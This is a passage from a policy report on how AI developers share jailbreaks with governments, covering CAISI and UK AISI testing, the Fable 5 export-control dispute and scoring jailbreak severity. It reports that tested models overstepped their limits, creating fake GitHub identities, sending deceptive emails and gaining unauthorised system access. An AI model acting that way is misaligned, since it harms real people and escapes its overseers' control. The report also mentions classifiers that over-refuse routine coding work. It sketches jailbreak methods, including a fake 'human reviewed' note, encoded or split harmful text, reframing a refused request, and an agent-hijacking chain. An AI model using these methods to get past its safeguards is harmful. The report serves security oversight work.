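The companies also have a lot of money at stake. According to Bloomberg, they fear that cheap imitations will take their customers. A person familiar with US officials' estimates told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year.

Whether distillation is considered acceptable also depends partly on commercial competition. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that people largely accept distillation by researchers who aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. By that standard, a company that copied Claude's ability to write advertisements could be in the wrong, even if its model were harmless. Under a standard based on safety, the judgment would instead depend on which dangerous abilities the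 student model had acquired and whether its developer had added safeguards.

Commercial and safety purposes mix in this exchange. That doesn't make it improper. Banks also protect their profits when they warn one another about fraud. But it weakens the rule that members may use what they receive only for safety and security, because the rule can't separate the two purposes when a security measure, such as blocking a copier's accounts, also protects revenue.

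The mixture may also make the companies' lawyers more cautious. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites Bloomberg's finding that the companies were limiting what they shared about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

The US government has been eager to help. In a memo of 23 April 2026, Kratsios's office promised to tell American AI companies which foreign groups were attempting large-scale distillation and what tactics they used, and to help the companies coordinate their defences. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill to create a voluntary, confidential channel for developers to give the government information about such attacks.

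The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed in June. It gave the Secretaries of War and Energy and the heads of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partners may exchange threat intelligence, attack models together to find weaknesses, and vet staff. Some of that work could reveal jailbreaks as well as copying. The memorandum does not mention the FMF, and it requires agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". A company that detects a copying campaign could therefore end up reporting it separately to its competitors and to several parts of the government.

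## How companies pass flaws directly to government testing bodies

A company can also work directly with a government, without involving its competitors. It gives a government testing body access to a model, and the testers look for ways past the safeguards and tell the company what they find. The company changes the safeguards, then the testers try again. The testing body is CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain. The company may also pass on jailbreaks it learns of after release, as Anthropic promised US officials in June 2026.

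### The testing agreements

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. These non-binding memoranda of understanding gave the institute access to models before and after release, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart on the feedback it gave the two companies. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

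Microsoft, Google and xAI signed testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. That total probably includes tests of models' capabilities as well as their safeguards, so it gives little idea of how many flaws CAISI has found.

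Amazon and Meta belong to the FMF but are not among these five companies, while xAI, now SpaceXAI, has an agreement with CAISI but is outside the FMF. CAISI could therefore be useful when a jailbreak works on both Claude and Grok, because it deals with both developers. It is unclear whether the agreements allow CAISI to tell one company about a flaw it found in another's model.

CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which began in November 2024 with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories took part through their parent departments. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members develop tests together and attack models in joint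 exercises. NIST's description of the taskforce doesn't make clear how many of these agencies will see the flaws in a model that a company gives CAISI.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own voluntary arrangements with the major developers. It says it looks for flaws with them to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure.

### What the company hands over

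When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, it had much more access than an outside attacker, who usually has only the finished product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied prototypes of unreleased safeguards, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

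All of this saves the testers time. A model that doesn't refuse gives them examples of dangerous answers, so they can check whether a jailbreak of the protected model produces anything as bad. They can read a monitor's reasoning to see why it blocked one wording and allowed another. If OpenAI had left the ban system on, the testers might have lost their accounts before finding a working attack.

Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI similar access before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version, then refine it against progressively stronger defences. They could also see how Anthropic's classifiers scored their attempts, which helped them tell whether a change of wording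 had brought them closer to getting through. Anthropic also gave them documentation of vulnerabilities it already knew about, in addition to the flaws they found themselves.

The drawback of such generous access is that testers may find flaws that an ordinary attacker would struggle to find. OpenAI reports that, towards the end of the 2025 work, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. It expects its monitoring would have flagged a real attacker and eventually led to a ban. This is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker could spread the attempts across many accounts.

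Removing safeguards also makes the tests themselves riskier. In July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI cyber evaluations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions included creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key cyber classifiers.

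According to OpenAI, UK AISI told the company on 3 August that models had gone beyond the scope of an evaluation begun on 25 July. OpenAI now wants clearer procedures for notifying companies of such incidents. UK AISI is building new network controls and real-time monitoring, which should make developers more willing to hand over unprotected models.

### A flaw that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent

The most detailed published example of this route concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and other computer systems on a person's behalf. CAISI's team had early access, which helped them learn how the system was built, and they attacked the released version in July 2025. They found two new security vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other protections made both useless to an attacker.

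The testers then combined the two vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection. The combination got past OpenAI's protections about half the time. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

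The attack relied on both ordinary software flaws in OpenAI's product and a weakness in how its AI handled instructions. Specialists in only one kind of flaw might have missed it. The software flaws may also help explain the quick fix, because OpenAI could patch them without making the agent immune to hijacking.

Anthropic's testers found flaws that were more clearly in the safeguards. They could get material past an early classifier entirely by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it, which Anthropic patched. They also found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack, a much bigger job than blocking one technique. The testers also built an automated system that repeatedly refined a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

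UK AISI's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met roughly once a week. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to enforce its policies better or train its classifiers further. UK AISI also found configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger during the work.

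These accounts are good evidence that government testers can find serious flaws and that companies will act on them. But OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the accounts about their own products, and neither company lists every reported flaw and how long it took to fix. In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), NIST said that CAISI's work with UK AISI had led to concrete security improvements, and referred readers to the companies' posts for the details.

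### Who else learns of the flaw

The public gets only a general description of these attacks. Anthropic's post, for example, mentions ciphers and harmful text split into innocent-looking pieces but doesn't include the prompts, so other developers can't use it to test their own models properly.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes anyone checking which other developers' models had the same flaws, which a coordinator such as CERT/CC would do. A company can still use the FMF to share what it learned. Anthropic developed a classifier for dangerous nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic said it would share the approach with the FMF so that other developers could build similar safeguards. Other developers would then learn the method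 of defence, but not necessarily the jailbreaks that a government tester had found.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The agreements with CAISI predate Executive Order 14409, which called for a separate arrangement for the government to see models before release. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design it in consultation with several other officials. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't name CAISI, but it gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

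The arrangement applies to any model that the director of the NSA designates a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others. The designation depends on a classified benchmark of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it was easy to jailbreak for biological weapons advice.

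Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. Access lasts for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed up to 90, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to other trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. If a developer gives a model to a few power companies before everyone else, the government gets access before those companies do.

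Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These should reassure a company that fears leaks or theft by someone inside the government. The order leaves the details to the framework, including whether an official who finds a jailbreak may pass it to another agency or an ally.

Section 3 of the order contains little about model vulnerabilities. Officials are to share their assessments of cyber capabilities with developers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to report flaws in the safeguards, and it doesn't call for developers to report jailbreaks. The clearinghouse in Section 2(d) is for flaws in software rather than in models. Government testers who have a model for 30 days may well find ways round its safeguards, and the developer would want to hear about them, but any promise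 to report them would have to be in the framework.

The order also states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking the order. But this protection covers only Section 3, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Later in June, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A company deciding in August whether to volunteer a model would have known about this.

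### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August officials discussed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini reported that there were no plans to publish it.

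Nolan, citing people familiar with the discussions, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, although one of those people said that it does not clearly define either term. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible. They would keep the models in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit the use of a model by its developer's employees during the review. Officials from several parts of the administration would run the review.

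Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but it leaves less time for repairs. The 2025 work at OpenAI involved repeated rounds of attack and repair over several months. A review of at most 30 days could find a jailbreak that needs new classifier training or a redesigned safeguard, and the company would then have to choose between delaying the launch and releasing the model with a known flaw.

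Open-weight models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove, appear to be outside the framework. This spares their developers a review, but some of those developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

The secrecy has drawn objections from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects to what looks like licensing under a different name. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency in charge so that people can see and question its decisions. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from left and right was calling for the rules to be published. Stan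 argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read them.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House didn't answer repeated requests for comment from CBS News, and Forlini could not establish whether the framework was kept secret for national security, to avoid outside criticism or for some other reason. The order classifies the benchmark, which is understandable because a published test could help a developer stay just below the threshold. But that argument doesn't seem to apply to the rules on confidentiality or on telling a company about flaws.

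The government and the companies also don't have to publish a review or even confirm that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive", but his statement doesn't show whether the reviewers found a jailbreak.

Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October 2026. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and says the unanswered questions include which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

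### The White House Accord

The accord that President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 is public. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

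The passages of the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contain no promise to share vulnerabilities with the government or other companies. Each company must monitor its models for risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check this monitoring, but they report to a committee of the company's own board.

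The signatories could use their meetings on standards to agree on rules for sharing jailbreaks, but the accord doesn't commit them to that. An external evaluator might be a government body, since the quoted wording requires only that the evaluator be independent. NDTV Profit notes that the accord doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

The accord has no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". Ten days later, a White House task force declared that companies must report security incidents involving their models, but it specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

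### American testers first

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Mint reported that the administration wanted to review the models and make sure that US systems were secure before partners received them.

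UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. UK AISI did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. The later request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed to ITPro that it had withheld them.

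The official's claim about a standing policy could still be true even though UK AISI had access to Astra, because OpenAI had also submitted that model to the US government, which may have tested it first. It is less clear whether the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. Mint treats the decision as apparent compliance with the request, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation.

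The US government has a reasonable argument for going first, because if a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, it will want to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. UK AISI can also test a public model after launch, although without special access it would have to work much like any other customer. It couldn't do this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic gave that model only to approved partners.

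The drawback is that fewer skilled people look for jailbreaks while the company can still fix them before release. UK AISI's testers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 within hours. A short delay would do little harm, but if US officials used their full 30 days and the company launched immediately afterwards, British testers would get the model at the same time as attackers.

The administration reversed the request in October. This restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately comment on the report (Rozen, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*), but Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the access in a speech on 12 October.

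Narayan was "very confident" that UK AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. The minister told Bloomberg, when asked how long the arrangement would last, that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Companies give UK AISI access voluntarily, and the events of September suggest that they will be reluctant to do so when the US government objects.

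## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

Companies had reason to take the US government's objections seriously. In June 2026, the government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it, and Anthropic suspended access for all users for more than two weeks. Officials acted after hearing about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found.

### How the report reached the government

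On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting trusted partners find and fix software flaws. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone but set its safety classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to obtain anything dangerous.

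Officials apparently knew about the launch in advance, though both accounts of this come from Anthropic's side. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), published two days later, Anthropic says it had explicit approval.

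Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on code that contained known or deliberately planted flaws. Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty specialist, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the task as ordinary maintenance. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

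*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies, were a concern.

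This version comes from people familiar with Amazon. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5, which would make Amazon's report less accidental. Amazon won't discuss its conversations with governments.

At least five other companies called officials by Friday morning, according to Axios. It is unclear what they reported. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, refers to reports that several companies had jailbroken the model. Anthropic understood that officials had received only one potential jailbreak.

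### The directive of 12 June

At about 1 pm on Friday, according to Anthropic's side, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. At 5:21 pm, a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model.

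In a letter to Anthropic seen by Bloomberg News, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even when it happens inside the United States. The directive therefore covered Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the directive didn't cover.

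CNAS says this was the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The letter relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, particularly those that customers use remotely on the company's servers. Courts have also treated published code as protected speech. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office told Lutnick that this seemed to be a significant new application of export control law and raised important questions for the rest of the industry. Commerce lifted the controls 12 days later, which left little time for a court to test them.

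### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X that weekend. In posts quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide Just 72 Hours After Becoming*, he said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused". Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

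A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic says it told officials that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same things.

The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak wasn't serious and kept Fable 5 online until the directive arrived. The accounts differ on whether it refused to fix the flaw and how much time it had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Financial Express, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials tried for nearly 24 hours. A period that long is hard to fit between Amazon's call on Thursday night and the letter on Friday afternoon, but several hours of talks are plausible. Neither side has published a record of the calls.

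Anthropic trained its eventual fix during more than two weeks of talks, so it probably couldn't have produced one in 90 minutes, but it could have paused access. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the restrictions would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause the model. Whether a pause would have been reasonable depends on what the jailbreak let people do.

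### How serious the jailbreak was

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the issue a "narrow potential jailbreak" and said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. By 30 June it had tested other models on the material in Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities.

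In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic didn't mention this in its statement of 12 June, but disclosed it on 30 June and said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Those models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, as well as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, so if the result is right, the jailbreak gave attackers very little they couldn't already get from other models.

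Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and it badly wanted the restrictions lifted. But it named the models, most of which anyone can use, so Amazon or the government could check the result. The administration has published no competing test.

Moussouris goes further than Anthropic and says the behaviour wasn't a bypass of the safeguards at all, because defenders need a model that can repair code and check the repair. That description seems wrong, because Fable 5 refused a direct request and then gave much the same help when the researchers reworded it. Moussouris is more convincing in saying that the help was useful to defenders and that blocking it would make the model worse at defence.

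An administration official made a different argument to Axios, saying that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the bar set by Mythos. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people can easily jailbreak Fable 5's safeguards, the risk could be large enough to justify intervention. Both arguments are about what an attacker could do with the model's full abilities, so they would support the directive if Amazon's technique had unlocked those abilities. Anthropic says it did not, and Moussouris's description of the paper is consistent with that.

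It was already known that Fable 5 could be jailbroken. CNAS notes that Anthropic's model card, the technical document describing the model, reported UK AISI's jailbreak, which sounds more worrying than Amazon's finding. A jailbreak alone therefore doesn't fully explain why the government acted when it did.

### Suspicions about foreign access

The directive also covered Mythos 5, whose users were Glasswing partners and did not need to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Concern about who had access to Mythos may explain its inclusion better than the jailbreak does.

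Several weeks earlier, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the same account, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Axios reports that the administration had also threatened Anthropic with such controls over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos.

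A source close to Anthropic agrees that the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company and says Anthropic did so quickly. The only support for the alleged link to China is the administration's own claim.

Albergotti also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This came from one unnamed person, and it was unclear which group was involved or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had never raised Chinese access during the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. Financial Express reports the suspicion as being that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's article, as updated on 13 June, does not make that connection.

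### The security leaders' letter

On Sunday 14 June, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* gives the letter's title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". The signatories asked the government to lift the restrictions, which they said hurt defenders more than attackers.

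They also argued that other leading models had the issue Amazon had found, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). More than 40 people had signed by Sunday evening, including Moussouris and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* later put the number at nearly 150.

The letter is good evidence that people who defend computer systems valued the models. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, though Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute.

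### How the restrictions ended

By Sunday, senior Anthropic staff were in Washington. The talks stalled on Tuesday 16 June but later resumed. According to Fortune (2026), co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The letter authorising this, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, also covered the organisations' foreign employees. Commerce had assessed the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In export control, diversion means technology reaching someone other than the approved recipient.

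The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique almost every time. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also wrongly flags more routine coding requests, which partly bears out Moussouris's warning about the downsides of a fix. Stamos, quoted in thezvi's *Fable #6*, expected security companies building products to turn to Chinese models because American ones refused too often.

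According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that the directive had treated as inadequate. Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, could have asked for its opinion before sending the letter, but it is unclear whether he did.

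In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick said that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks associated with the models", according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The company also agreed to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that Anthropic must notify the government of malicious activity involving its models. The law firm Spencer Fane quotes a clause reserving Commerce's right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic doesn't "adhere to its commitments". The detailed terms of those commitments are not public.

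Anthropic published four commitments of its own the same day:

- **Telling the government about jailbreaks.** Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, send them its threat intelligence reports before publication, and join the clearinghouse planned under Executive Order 14409.
- **Early access.** For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, government testers will get both the model and its safeguards before broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
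- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for its tests.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The promise to report jailbreaks matters most here, because Anthropic may learn of many that government testers never find. But Anthropic decides which ones are "significant". The published version sets no deadline and doesn't specify whether officials will receive the working prompts or only a description. Without the prompts, officials would struggle to check the company's judgment.

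It is also unclear how voluntary the promise is. If it is among the commitments in Lutnick's letter, Commerce could respond to a late report by restricting the model again. Other developers face no equivalent condition, although the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 the same month. OpenAI complied, but *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

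### A report without a procedure

The early steps resembled ordinary vulnerability disclosure. Amazon found a flaw and told the product's maker. It is unclear whether Amazon also used the Frontier Model Forum's exchange.

The process broke down when a chief executive passed the report to the Treasury Secretary. Nobody had agreed who should reproduce the attack, how serious it had to be before officials acted, or how long the developer should have to respond. Anthropic and several partners began drafting a severity scale only afterwards.

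CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process for such reports, in which they would reproduce the jailbreak, try variations and test it on other companies' models before judging the risk. Testing other models would have addressed June's main factual dispute within days, perhaps hours. Officials could then choose a proportionate response, from asking for a patch to requiring identity checks or, in a severe case, cutting off public access.

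Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on law and technical facts. The disagreement was over how the government used its power and on what evidence.

Officials also need to check a report themselves because the company that made it may have conflicting interests. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, but also competes with it. Nothing published shows that Amazon acted in bad faith, and Herrera and Nolan couldn't establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. If officials tested a report's claims properly, the company's motive would matter less because they wouldn't have to rely on its description.

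### Does the suspension discourage reporting?

Companies will probably now tell the government less. Any executive deciding whether to report a jailbreak will remember that Anthropic lost its two newest models within about a day of officials learning about a flaw, just after it had filed to sell shares to the public.

But staying silent would not have protected Anthropic, because Amazon supplied the report. A developer could just as reasonably conclude that it should brief officials with its own tests before a competitor calls them. The administration also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the report, so other companies might become quicker to fix jailbreaks or pause models without becoming less willing to disclose jailbreaks.

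The incentives differ for a company that finds a flaw in someone else's model. Amazon suffered no known penalty beyond employees' jokes that it had "snitched", while Anthropic suffered the consequences. If anything, this makes reporting a competitor more attractive. Amazon may be unusual, though, because it had invested in Anthropic and so had something to lose.

Independent experts may have more to fear. After Moussouris defended Fable 5, people in the administration called the researcher a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. That could make others reluctant to review a disputed report, especially if they rely on government work. Security specialists also warned that developers might remove useful abilities from their models to avoid punishment, which would be a serious loss but a different problem from hiding jailbreaks.

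Anthropic's later behaviour is the best available evidence, and it suggests more reporting. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a public channel for cyber jailbreaks and promised to notify officials. The promise is weak evidence of what a company would choose freely, because Anthropic made it while the government could still restrict its models. On 30 July, Anthropic also reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had decided to keep embarrassing failures quiet.

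One company's record can't rule out a deterrent effect on the others. Anthropic was already under scrutiny, so it had more reason than most to look cooperative. Detecting the effect would require the number of jailbreaks developers reported to CAISI before and after June, which neither the companies nor the government publishes.

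## How the severity of a jailbreak is scored

Much of the June dispute was about how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, and Anthropic and the administration had no agreed way to measure that. When the restrictions ended, Anthropic said the whole industry lacked one. Developers had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act.

When a developer tells an official that a jailbreak is "serious", the official can't tell whether it would embarrass the company or help someone attack a hospital. Reports from several developers are even harder to judge because each developer uses its own terms. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which does little to help officials compare companies. A shared scale would also make promises easier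 to check. Anthropic and the government could agree on a score above which the company must report a jailbreak, instead of leaving Anthropic to decide which ones are "significant" enough.

Developers also need a way to choose which jailbreaks to fix, because they will never fix them all. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

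### The scale for software flaws

The software industry has had a common scale for nearly two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* lists the bands: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. Many organisations set their patching deadlines by these bands. The base score, which is the core of the rating, describes the flaw itself and stays the same over time.

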